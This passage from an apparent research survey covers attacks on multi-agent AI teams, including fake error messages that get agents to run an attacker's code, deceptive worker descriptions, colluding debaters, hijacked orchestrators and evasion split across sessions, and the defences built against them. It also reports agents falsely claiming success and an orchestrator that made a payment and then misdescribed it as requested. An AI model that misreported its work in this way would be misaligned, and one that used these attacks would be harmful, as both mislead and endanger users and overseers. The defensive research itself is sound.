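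On another set of tests, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60 percent of attacks that needed only one permitted action. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of banned combinations, about 40 percent of the attempted thefts succeeded, so the protection depends on the list being complete. An attacker can also get around it by reading a file in one session and sending it in the next, because each session starts a new record of actions.

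The protection made the agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. The drop varied by type of task, and travel tasks showed no drop when the simulated person gave approval.

| | DelegateGuard | Agentic Principal Chain |
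|---|---|---|
| Checks when an agent delegates | The new grant adds no purpose, data, operation or destination, and allows fewer further delegations | The software narrows the scope, keeps every ban, and carries over used budgets |
| Checks before an action | Holder, purpose, operation, data, destination, and cancellation | Identity, scope, earlier actions, budgets, task, approval, and logging |
| Main attacks blocked | Sending data to forbidden destinations, widening a grant, and acting after cancellation | Stealing data through banned combinations, and exceeding delegated scope |
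| Attacks that got through | Secrets sent to a permitted public destination | Harmful single actions within scope, and attacks split across sessions |
| Usefulness lost | None in the five workflows tested | 8.6 or 13.9 points on AgentDojo |

The last row doesn't show that DelegateGuard has lower overhead, because its developers designed the five workflows themselves and wrote a suitable first grant for each, while Muruaga used a broader public test. There is less evidence on delegation itself for the Agentic Principal Chain. Muruaga checked it in 99 constructed scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result.

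Both systems also have a gap in the code-review task, where banning the combination of reading secret code and posting publicly would stop the leaks but also the legitimate reviews.

Ji and colleagues take another approach, mandatory access control. An administrator labels every agent, tool and database and sets fixed rules for how information may flow between them, instead of issuing a grant for each task. Their system, SEAgent, tracks that flow across agents and can block an action, allow it or ask the user. This addresses a second weakness they describe in Android, where one app can read private data, another can access the internet, and together they can send the data out.

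SEAgent stopped every attack in the tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system. But Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. This minimum is often unknown in advance, as they acknowledge, so fixed rules can only approximate it.

### What common toolkits leave out

Few of these protections are built into the software that developers commonly use. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements for a team in which an attacker may fully control any model's output. Software should be able to trace each permission back to a person, narrow it at every delegation, tie it to the agent that holds it, and let it expire quickly. It should also replace keys automatically, cancel permissions promptly, and log every privileged action. The most important requirement, according to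 Dantuluri and Sundi, is to make authorisation decisions outside the model, because an attacker who controls the model would otherwise control those decisions too.

They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its forbidden tool calls went through. They inspected the code of the other two. None of the three claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, does better. Its specification provides for short-lived credentials and partly meets five other requirements, but it doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

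Existing standards for online identity don't fully solve the problem either. OAuth, which lets one application act for a user in another, has an extension that can record a chain of parties acting on each other's behalf. But as Muruaga points out, that record doesn't determine how much permission should shrink at each step, or which permitted actions an agent must not combine.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that issues a narrower credential at each delegation and checks every tool call. With the broker, a hijacked worker could perform 1.5 actions on average in 2,000 simulated cases, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The larger number depends on the size of the simulation, but the comparison shows the risk of sharing credentials. OpenAI's longer-running service, where workers inherit the main agent's credentials for outside tools, seems closer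 to the shared arrangement.

Each check took under three millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave it out. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they tested the broker only against attacks of their own design. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged credentials, but it accepted a stolen one when the attacker could also impersonate the agent that owned it. Even a perfect broker could not stop a hijacked worker from misusing the one or two actions its task requires.

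## Can a worker or an outside document take over the routing?

A worker with very few permissions can still steer a team if the orchestrator relies on its reports. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), for example, the orchestrator decides whether to assign more work, wait or finish based on the task, the workers' reports and the work still in progress. Anyone who can shape those reports can influence that decision, including a dishonest worker or the author of a web page that an honest worker has read. Researchers call attacks that redirect a team this way control-flow hijacking.

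A worker's report can be wrong even when no one is attacking the system. In the system described in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a worker reports a status such as "done" or "blocked" after each attempt. It may say it is blocked when it could continue, misjudge its progress, claim to have finished when it hasn't, or declare a possible task impossible. The system therefore checks any claim of completion against criteria that are independent of the worker's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that false claims were common in a sample of coding agents' reports, often alongside real edits and passing tests. The report may also be the only account a later agent has of what was done.

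### False error messages

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this trust in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, a third open-source toolkit. In the tests, a user asked a team to open a file or web page that the attacker had written, which contained a fake error message. The worker that opened it reported the error as its own, and the team looked for another way to get the content, as it would after a real error. That led an agent to run the attacker's code.

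Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as the contents of a page, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the team uses to decide what to do next. The teams trusted the metadata because it came from their own workers, although its content came from the attacker. This made the worker, in effect, a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that is tricked into misusing its authority.

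The table shows the percentage of trials in which the malicious code ran. The first two columns average the paper's results for each model. (The paper's printed averages for AutoGen don't match those results, apparently because values were swapped between the two columns.) The last column shows how often older prompt injection attacks succeeded.

| How the team chose the next step | Web page | Local file | Older prompt injection |
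|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, manager with a plan | 67 | 58 | 0 |
| AutoGen, selector model | 70 | 64 | Not measured |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 77 | 58 | 1 |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 53 | 58 | 0 |
| MetaGPT, default data agent | 49 | 2 | 0 |

A fixed rotation was no safer than letting a model choose the next agent. An attacker can't change the order of a rotation, but doesn't need to, because the agent that runs code gets a turn in every round and can read the false report in the shared conversation.

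The models' own caution didn't protect the teams either. When a user directly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out. But when the request arrived through a web page, teams running on GPT-4o ran the malicious code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the toolkit and how it chose the next step. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the team finished describing a harmless file and went on to explore the folder, where it found and ran an attack file that nobody had directed it to.

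These experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current teams. Later tests on newer models, described below, show that orchestrators can still be vulnerable to misleading reports.

### A worker's description of itself

Orchestrators also rely on the workers' descriptions, which they read before any work begins. An outside company that supplies a worker usually writes that worker's description. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one such description could change how a planner used the rest of the team.

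The researchers used a team of agents, with a planner and seven workers, to answer questions from GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. They added misleading text to the database worker's description but left its code alone, so the worker itself remained harmless. They didn't change the other workers, the planner's instructions or the users' requests.

In the most damaging version, the added text discouraged the planner from using the web-search worker. The share of tasks that used web search fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the success rate fell from 84 to 37 percent. The team also used 87 percent fewer tokens, so a developer who looked only at cost might have thought the new worker was an improvement.

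Yu and colleagues tried seven other changes, and each lowered the success rate, to between 57 and 75 percent. One led the planner to divide each task into an average of 6.3 pieces instead of two, which roughly doubled the time taken. Another led it to add so many unnecessary checks that the team's token use more than doubled. The percentages seem to come from only about 50 tasks, so chance may account for part of the smaller drops. But the three attacks they repeated on a second system, OWL, also lowered its success rate. Those three also changed the plans of six planner models in the intended direction.

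The database worker could do this damage without taking a turn. In one example, the planner had to find the difference between the numbers of layers in two AI models. Normally, it planned for the web worker to look up both numbers. After the attack on web search, it asked a reasoning worker to supply them without looking anything up. Neither plan included the database worker. In the online shop, the description of a newly added translation worker could similarly discourage the planner from using the reviewer, even for a change with nothing to translate.

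Such a description wouldn't necessarily stand out for its wording. Yu and colleagues had a model classify the content of 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces into four categories: what the agent does, what input it needs, what it returns, and any limits on its use. On each marketplace, around 90 percent or more of the descriptions left out the input, and at least 23 percent contained something outside the four categories, such as sweeping claims of ability.

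Their defence, DescGuard, rewrites a description when a developer adds the worker. It removes emphatic wording, keeps only the four kinds of information, and restates them as facts about that worker alone. In the web-search attack, DescGuard brought the use of web search back to 57 percent of tasks and the success rate back to 84 percent. It also largely restored the success rate in the two other attacks they tested, though the planner still assigned more unnecessary work than usual in one of them. With honest descriptions, the success rate dropped by only two points. But DescGuard doesn't check whether a worker can do what its description claims, so a specific false claim could pass through unchanged.

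### Claims about a rival

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, propose a rule that could catch some misleading descriptions without checking whether they are true. They studied agents choosing between software packages, not between workers. In each of their main tests, one package's description falsely claimed that a rival package was obsolete or no longer properly maintained. The description gave the agent no instructions, and the package's publisher had the right to edit it.

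Their rule is to check whether the publisher has standing to make the claim. A publisher may describe its own package, and a platform may authorise particular parties to make other kinds of claims, such as marking a package as abandoned. Otherwise, a publisher has no standing to describe a rival. A program can apply this rule without investigating the rival if it knows who wrote the text and which package each claim is about. A model has to identify the package, and it can make mistakes.

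Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 tests even when every description named its publisher. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the claims reduced this to 51 tests, and removing the offending sentence reduced it to zero. In honest descriptions, the rule flagged only 0.9 percent of the pairs tested.

Across 13 other models, the attack worked in about half of the decisions, but it never worked on some and almost always worked on others. Its success also depended on what the agent could check for itself. When agents chose between products by a star rating they could see, misleading claims changed only 3 to 7 percent of decisions.

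A similar rule might have stopped the attack on the web-search worker, since a database worker has no authority to describe other workers. But it wouldn't stop a worker from exaggerating its own abilities. It would also miss general planning advice, such as dividing tasks into many small pieces, because it isn't a claim about another worker. DescGuard is meant to remove such advice as well.

### The brand name on a worker

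Even a short label can affect which worker an orchestrator trusts. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested this with TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator can consult up to four workers. One worker has a risky hidden goal, such as ignoring security problems or carrying out an attack, while the other three try to serve the user. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it must assign each change to a worker.

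In some tasks, the orchestrator saw labels showing which workers supposedly belonged to its own model family, meaning models from the same developer. It obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when the labels were truthful and 74.6 percent when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on who controlled the work. The risky worker's advice determined what the team did in 18.1 percent of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones.

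Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels alone. But in the examples they give, the models behind the workers change along with the labels. If the same is true of the wider comparison, some of the difference may come from the models.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed clean-up program contained a harmful script. An outside worker, wrongly labelled as one of the orchestrator's own family, received the job and ran the script. The worker that really belonged to the family was only asked to inspect the script. A third worker checked the result after the script had deleted the files, and the team reported success.

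When the orchestrator received at least one response that contradicted the risky worker, it still followed the risky advice or left that worker in charge in 72 percent of cases, averaged across 16 combinations of model and agent software. When orchestrators could choose how many workers to consult, no response was contradicted in 73 percent of tasks.

In tasks where the orchestrator heard from all four workers and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of cases when the orchestrator changed course before the first action and in 56.5 percent when it changed course afterwards.

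The researchers tried to reduce the influence of labels in teams led by the model MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures across three agent programs, but the score for harm at the end of the task fell in only one program and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in the worst case. A genuine label shows who the worker is, but not whether its advice is safe. A language model assigned most of these scores, and it agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

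### How Kaer limits what workers can report

The planner can't ignore its workers, because they are often the first to discover that a plan won't work. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets workers report a failure without writing anything the planner will read.

A user gives Kaer a task and a list of the capabilities the team may use for it. A trusted registry records what each worker can do and which other workers may receive its results. The planner then writes a short plan. Each step has one worker, an instruction, a set of permitted capabilities and any earlier results it needs.

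Before the work starts, ordinary code checks the plan. For a step j, let Aⱼ be its worker and Cⱼ the capabilities it may use. The main conditions are:

Cⱼ ⊆ offered(Aⱼ), Cⱼ ⊆ allowed(task), and Aⱼ ∈ recipients(Aᵢ) whenever step j uses the result of step i

The worker must have the necessary capabilities, the user must have allowed them for this task, and the worker must be entitled to see the results it receives. The result of every step except the last must also be used later. During the work, a tool gate blocks any call outside the current step's permissions.

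A worker ends its step by reporting either success, with a result, or failure. If it reports failure, Kaer handles the problem in three stages:

1. **A fixed list of reasons.** The worker selects one or more of twelve reasons, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The tool gate can add reasons of its own, including a thirteenth for a worker that never reports back. The worker may also write notes on its progress, but Kaer shows them only to the same worker if it tries again.
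2. **A fixed set of repairs.** The planner reads the reasons and chooses from seven kinds of change. It can rerun a step, reword its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another worker, add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. It cannot change completed steps.
3. **A new policy check.** The software applies the changes to a copy of the plan and repeats the original checks. If the new plan needs a capability that the user didn't allow, the software asks the user. The new plan replaces the old one only if it passes.

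Kaer also limits the number of repairs, so a worker can't keep the team replanning forever. A worker can send only 4,095 combinations of the twelve reasons (2¹² − 1), and none can contain a web address, a file name or an instruction. It can still lie about why it failed, but the planner decides how to respond.

### How well the restrictions worked

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to test Kaer. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle that the team of agents discovers only while working, such as a broken document reader or data in an unexpected place. They combined these tasks with 14 goals for an attacker, such as ending the work early, locking a database or having another worker run a harmful script. In every attack, the attacker controlled the worker that reads files. This attacker was more powerful than the one in the tests by Triedman and colleagues, which controlled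 only the documents.

They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no special defence against such attacks, and with ControlValve, an earlier defence. As they describe it, ControlValve analyses the task before work begins and sets rules for which agents may act in which order and what instructions they may receive. It then blocks any step that breaks the rules, which can include a legitimate step if the need for it becomes clear only after work begins.

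In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of 820 attacks that failed, and the second is the percentage of 70 runs without an attacker in which the team completed the task.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3 / 64.3 | 88.0 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 41.4 |
| Kaer with written failure reports | 75.7 / 74.3 | 76.3 / 60.0 | 72.3 / 51.4 |
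| ControlValve | 69.8 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 34.3 | 78.7 / 54.3 |
| Magentic-One | 35.0 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 78.6 | 50.1 / 84.3 |

The version in the second row kept the fixed repairs and policy checks but let workers explain failures in their own words instead of choosing from the fixed list of reasons. More attacks succeeded with every model.

Kaer's advantage over ControlValve is large with GPT-5.6 Sol but only about one point with DeepSeek. It also varies by type of attack. With Sol, attempts to end the work early never succeeded under Kaer but succeeded 59 percent of the time under ControlValve. Attempts to lock the database, however, succeeded more often under Kaer (20 percent) than under ControlValve (5 percent).

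### False reports of success

In the attacks in the table, the malicious worker could choose whether to report success or failure. In most of the attacks that worked against Kaer, the worker reported success, because the basic system doesn't examine the results of steps reported as successful. A worker could do nothing and report that it had finished, or put instructions for the next worker into its result.

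Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that compares each result with the step's instruction. If the model rejects the result, it selects reasons from the same fixed list, and the planner repairs the plan as usual. The worker's text might mislead the checking model, but the checking model can't pass any of that text to the planner.

The researchers tested the added check against a worker that always reports success. Without the check, 86.6 percent of these attacks failed with Sol and 87.0 percent with Terra. With it, 96.8 percent failed with both models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 92.3 and 88.0 percent in the table, because the attackers behaved differently. The researchers didn't test the check against a worker that could choose whether to report success or failure.

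The check also helped when no one was attacking. With DeepSeek, honest workers often reported success after producing an incomplete or incorrect result. Checking the results raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70. It made little difference with the two GPT models, whose workers made fewer such errors.

### What Kaer costs and leaves open

Kaer completed far fewer tasks than Magentic-One with every model. With both GPT models, it solved the same eight of the 14 tasks and rarely completed the other six. In most of those six, a worker needed to tell the planner something it had discovered, such as where to find the missing data, but could not express it using the list of reasons. Magentic-One's orchestrator could read both that kind of information and an attacker's instructions.

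Reading the replies sometimes made Magentic-One safer, too. With Sol, its orchestrator detected every time the malicious worker skipped its work, while basic Kaer missed this in 34 percent of attempts. The added check almost eliminated these failures.

The check didn't solve the problem of a worker that falsely claims it can't do a job. The planner may then give the job to another worker, which may be what the attacker wants. Most attacks that still succeeded with the check worked this way. They are hard to prevent because giving the job to another worker is also the sensible response to an honest report. A worker could also falsely claim that it is missing inputs to obtain other workers' results, though only results that the policy allows it to see, and only until the team runs out of repairs.

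Kaer's policy limits what workers may do but doesn't require any particular worker to take part. In the online shop, the planner could respond to a failed review by removing the reviewer's step, and the new plan could still pass every check listed above. The reviewer's veto would still depend on the publishing tool.

Kaer also trusts its planner, orchestrator and registry. If outside companies wrote some of the registry's descriptions, misleading text of the kind Yu and colleagues studied could still reach the planner, because the fixed list of reasons applies only to failure reports.

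## What happens when the orchestrator itself fails?

Kaer and most of the other defences described so far protect an orchestrator from its workers and assume that the orchestrator itself is sound. But the orchestrator can stop working or make a mistake, or an attacker can turn it against the user.

Suppose the online shop's planner crashes just after the researcher reports. The coder and the reviewer never get a turn, the discount codes don't appear, and the owner soon notices. If the planner instead leaves out the remark about negative charges, as in the original example, the owner may learn of the bug only when a customer exploits it. If an attacker has altered the planner's instructions, the planner might ask the coder to copy card numbers to an outside address as part of a "checkout test", and the coder might comply in good faith.

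The remedies differ too. Restarting the planner would fix the crash, but it might not fix the oversight, because the same model can make the same mistake again. It wouldn't help against the attacker if the altered instructions load again.

### Taking the orchestrator away

One way to find out how much a team depends on an agent is to run the team without it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared several versions of this test on teams with and without an orchestrator. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes a single agent and keeps the rest:

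contribution of an agent = success rate of the full team − success rate without that agent

A more thorough measure, the Shapley value, averages the difference an agent makes across all combinations of the other agents. It can reveal, for example, that two workers each seem dispensable only because either can cover for the other. But it needs many more runs, and Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well with between a twelfth and a half of the computation.

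The researchers also scored how evenly contributions were spread across a team, from 0 if one agent accounted for everything to 1 if all contributed equally. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, centralised teams scored 0.58 when the researchers removed agents, and the orchestrator accounted for much of the contribution. When they kept every agent but swapped its model, GPT-5.4, for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose to 0.93.

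Much of this difference probably arises because a team without an orchestrator has nobody to assign the work. Removal therefore partly tests whether the team can run at all, which makes it the better guide to the effects of a crash. An orchestrator running on a different model still hands out tasks, even if less well, so replacing the model better shows the effects of a less capable planner. Neither test covers an orchestrator that works against the user.

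Because repeated runs are expensive, some researchers have a model predict the effect of the removal instead. Lu and colleagues found this unreliable. On PlanCraft, the predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

### A weaker planner or weaker workers

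*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of two agents, a planner and an executor, on 84 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The planner can view but not change the user's files and accounts. It writes a plan that lists each tool call and its settings, and the executor is told to follow that plan exactly.

A weak planner reduced task completion more than a weak executor did. Teams with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner completed about 30 percent of the tasks, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, the team completed about half.

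The planner's memory also mattered. A team with a GPT-5 planner and a GPT-5-mini executor completed 69.5 percent of the tasks when neither agent kept a record of earlier steps, and 86.6 percent when only the planner did. Giving the executor a memory as well did not raise the rate further. An orchestrator that loses its history partway through a job could therefore noticeably lower a team's success rate even if it never crashes or receives false information.

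Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a side experiment in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams that searched the web for hard-to-find information. For models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator even beat a team of only strong models, by 42 to 32 percent, but the same mixture lowered performance with OpenAI's and Google's models.

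The division of labour probably explains the disagreement. In Dong and colleagues' teams, the planner makes nearly all the decisions because the executor receives a finished plan. In a web search, workers choose their own queries and interpret what they find, so a capable worker can make up for a vague assignment. A mediocre orchestrator does more harm when the developer leaves more of the decisions to it.

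An honest orchestrator can also act on bad advice. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five debaters and one orchestrator. The debaters work on a task separately, read each other's answers and revise their own once. The orchestrator then reads the final answers and decides what the team will do. Only the orchestrator may change files or make payments.

In one test, a user asked the team to update an address from a file. The file also contained a request, added by an attacker, to look at a nearby bill. The bill was ordinary, with a rental charge of 98.70 and payment instructions. Two of the five debaters initially recommended paying it, and all five recommended it after reading each other's answers. The orchestrator updated the address, paid the bill, and then described the payment as part of the user's request. A single agent with the same files read the bill but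 did not pay it.

Nobody had altered the orchestrator's instructions, and the attacker had only asked the team to read the bill. The orchestrator was the team's last chance to compare the payment with what the user wanted, but it apparently treated the debaters' agreement as sufficient.

### An orchestrator under an attacker's control

Dong and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. They altered the standing instructions of either the planner or the executor so that it would pursue an attacker's goal alongside the user's task. Some goals were harmful actions, such as changing the user's bank password, and others were leaks of private data, such as a contact list. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

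| Attacker's goal | Models in the team | Attacker controls the planner | Attacker controls the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | GPT | 84.4 | 70.9 |
| Harmful action | Gemini | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Leak of private data | Gemini | 76.8 | 63.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that corrupting the planner is worse, because its errors spread through the whole plan. That fits two of the rows, but for harmful actions in the Gemini team, it made no difference which agent the attacker controlled. This isn't so surprising, since the executor holds the tools and can change a password without the planner's help.

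Attacks on messages gave similar results. In the GPT team, text calling for a harmful action succeeded 82.0 percent of the time when the researchers added it to the planner's input and 60.6 percent when they added it to the plan on its way to the executor. In the Gemini team, the rates were closer, at 88.6 and 85.4 percent.

In the message attacks, the GPT team used two different models, GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, while the Gemini team used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. Some of the GPT gap may therefore come from the models rather than their positions. The researchers also worded the attacks differently for each model family. They told the executor to carry out every step, so the tests covered a team in which no agent is supposed to question the planner.

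Liu and colleagues found a much larger contrast between an attacker who controls workers and one who controls the orchestrator. They first had three of the five debaters collude on a wrong answer. With GPT-4o in every role, this spoiled 28.3 percent of the answers the team got right without an attack. The figure fell to 6.9 percent with GPT-5 and 3.3 percent with GPT-6 Astra. These rates are rough, because only about half of the 100 questions counted in the GPT-4o test, but the colluding majority usually failed even with that older model.

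At most 3.3 percent of honest debaters who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The orchestrator also resisted in many cases by weighing the evidence instead of counting votes. In a related attack, three debaters received forged documents naming John Clarke as a winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The other two found genuine coverage naming John Clauser, and the orchestrator chose Clauser. A single agent given the forged documents answered Clarke.

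Collusion worked when the orchestrator relied on the majority. When asked for the highest-grossing film of all time, three colluding debaters answered *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest debaters first answered *Avatar*, correctly, but became unsure during the debate, and the orchestrator cited the majority in its decision.

When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the team gave a wrong answer every time. This follows from the test's design, because the altered instructions told the orchestrator to ignore the debaters and return a particular wrong answer. The result therefore doesn't show how easily an attacker could gain control of an orchestrator, but it does confirm that in this layout five honest debaters who all know the right answer cannot get it to the user.

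### Why hierarchies look both sturdy and fragile

Three other studies seem to conflict on whether a central agent makes a team more robust, but the central agent doesn't fail in any of their main comparisons. The studies differ mostly in what goes wrong elsewhere and in how much spare information the central agent has when that happens.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty worker in each of six teams that wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences or judged texts. They either instructed the worker to make subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 percent of their performance, flat teams 10.5 percent and linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, 23.7 percent. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchy, of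 9.2 and 12.1 percent. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still cite the ranking.

Besides their structure, the hierarchical teams had the advantage that several of their agents worked on the same problem, so a judge or evaluator could compare a faulty answer with a sound one. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code, and no other agent produced an alternative. One linear team and one flat team also did only coding, the task that faults damaged most, which may have widened the gap.

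Huang and colleagues did look briefly at faults higher up. A two-agent coding team scored 25.3 out of 100 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. A larger team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Faults in the agents that set the tasks did more harm, though each gap is only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems. Neither team was one of the study's hierarchical teams, so the results don't show how the sturdiest layout copes with a faulty agent at the top.

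Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each the same total budget, in 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The figure was 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator but also let workers message each other.

These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced along the way. They do not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Average success rates were 37.0 percent for independent agents, 46.3 percent for centralised teams and 46.6 percent for a single agent.

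Independent agents are also a weak baseline for judging the orchestrator, because the program joined their answers together without a vote or any check for contradictions. The study therefore supports the claim that some checking is better than none. It doesn't show that a single orchestrator has to do the checking, since peer-to-peer teams succeeded slightly more often than orchestrated ones, at 47.7 percent.

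The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, where workers could study filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before, they lowered it from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. In one crafting task, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. Centralised teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that all the agents could already see. An orchestrator can thus hurt a team by dividing work unnecessarily, even if every message is accurate.

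The evidence against hierarchies comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They disturbed messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, on tasks such as repairing software and finding information on websites. Their main experiment used five kinds of fault at the point where a worker hands over its evidence:

- **Non-delivery:** the message never arrives.
- **Timeout:** the message misses its deadline.
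- **Partial content:** the message is readable but lacks some of the required evidence.
- **Semantic corruption:** the message is readable but its content has changed.
- **Stale replay:** the receiver gets out-of-date information.

A sixth fault dropped the request containing the worker's instructions. Across all these faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones.

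The sequential team has a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision, and the evidence passes along that chain. The "flat" team, which is not flat in the usual sense, has the same chain, but the deciding agent also receives a copy of the worker's evidence directly. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor assigns the task and receives the evidence back in a single message.

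The spare line accounts for nearly all of the difference. When the evidence message disappeared, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than teams with either of the other two layouts. When a fault occurred before the worker produced its evidence, the layouts differed by less than one point, because both lines depended on the same missing information. Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred where the spare line could help, so the 53 percent reflects the choice of faults as well as the layout.

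A developer could add the same line to a hierarchy. In the online shop, the reviewer could send its verdict to both the planner and the publishing tool, so the verdict would still arrive if one message were lost. The planner would still direct the work, but it would no longer be the only route for the evidence.

A spare line helps only if the fault doesn't reach it too. In a follow-up test, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on both lines, and the flat team failed all 18 runs, even with extra checks. The spare line also did little to protect against faulty messages that looked valid. About 17 percent of runs in both the sequential and the flat teams ended in silent failure, where the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble but later failed.

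Huang and Zhou's studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because in both, the central agent's performance depended on having a second source for the same information. It coped well with a faulty worker when other workers had tried the same problem, but badly with a faulty message when it had no other source.

Neither study tests an orchestrator that stops working. Zhou and colleagues left out faults in the controller's first message because losing it can prevent the team from starting. Losing that message is the closest equivalent to an orchestrator crashing at the start, and a spare line further down would not fix it.

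### A hub that catches errors and makes its own

A hypothetical calculation can compare the benefit of checking with the risk of relying on the agent that checks. Suppose five workers do separate parts of a job, each makes a serious error 10 percent of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. A central agent, or hub, catches and corrects 80 percent of the errors but ruins the job by itself 2 percent of the time.

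Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, provides a formula for most of this. Let n be the number of workers, p each worker's error rate and d the share of errors that the hub catches. The probability of failure is:

without a hub: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

with a hub that never fails: 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Without a hub, the job succeeds only if all five workers are right, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so it fails 41 percent of the time. With the hub, each worker's chance of an uncorrected error falls from 10 to 2 percent, and the job fails 9.6 percent of the time.

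Banu's formula leaves out the hub's own failures. If h is the probability that the hub ruins the job, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With h at 2 percent, the job fails 11.4 percent of the time, still far less often than without a hub. Only h varies in the next table.

| How often the hub itself fails | How often the job fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
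| 20% | 27.7% |
| 35% | 41% |
| 50% | 54.8% |

The hub stops being worthwhile when it fails about 35 percent of the time. At the original rate of 2 percent, the workers still cause more failures than the hub. Halving their error rate would reduce failures from 11.4 to 6.8 percent, while halving the hub's would reduce them only to 10.5 percent. But the job cannot fail less often than the hub does, so as the workers improve, the hub accounts for a growing share of failures.

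All the inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the hub is equally likely to catch each one. Agents running on the same model may well make the same mistake, and a hub on that model may miss it too. Banu also cautions against using Kim and colleagues' 17.2 and 4.4 as inputs, since those figures average over many different tasks and don't correspond to n, p or d.

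The calculation understates the danger of a deliberate attack because it treats the hub's failures as accidents, equally likely on every job, whereas an attacker can choose the job. A hub that fails on the largest 2 percent of payments is much more worrying than one that fails on a random 2 percent, though both have the same average failure rate. On the job the attacker chooses, h is effectively 100 percent, so the formula gives certain failure however good the workers are.

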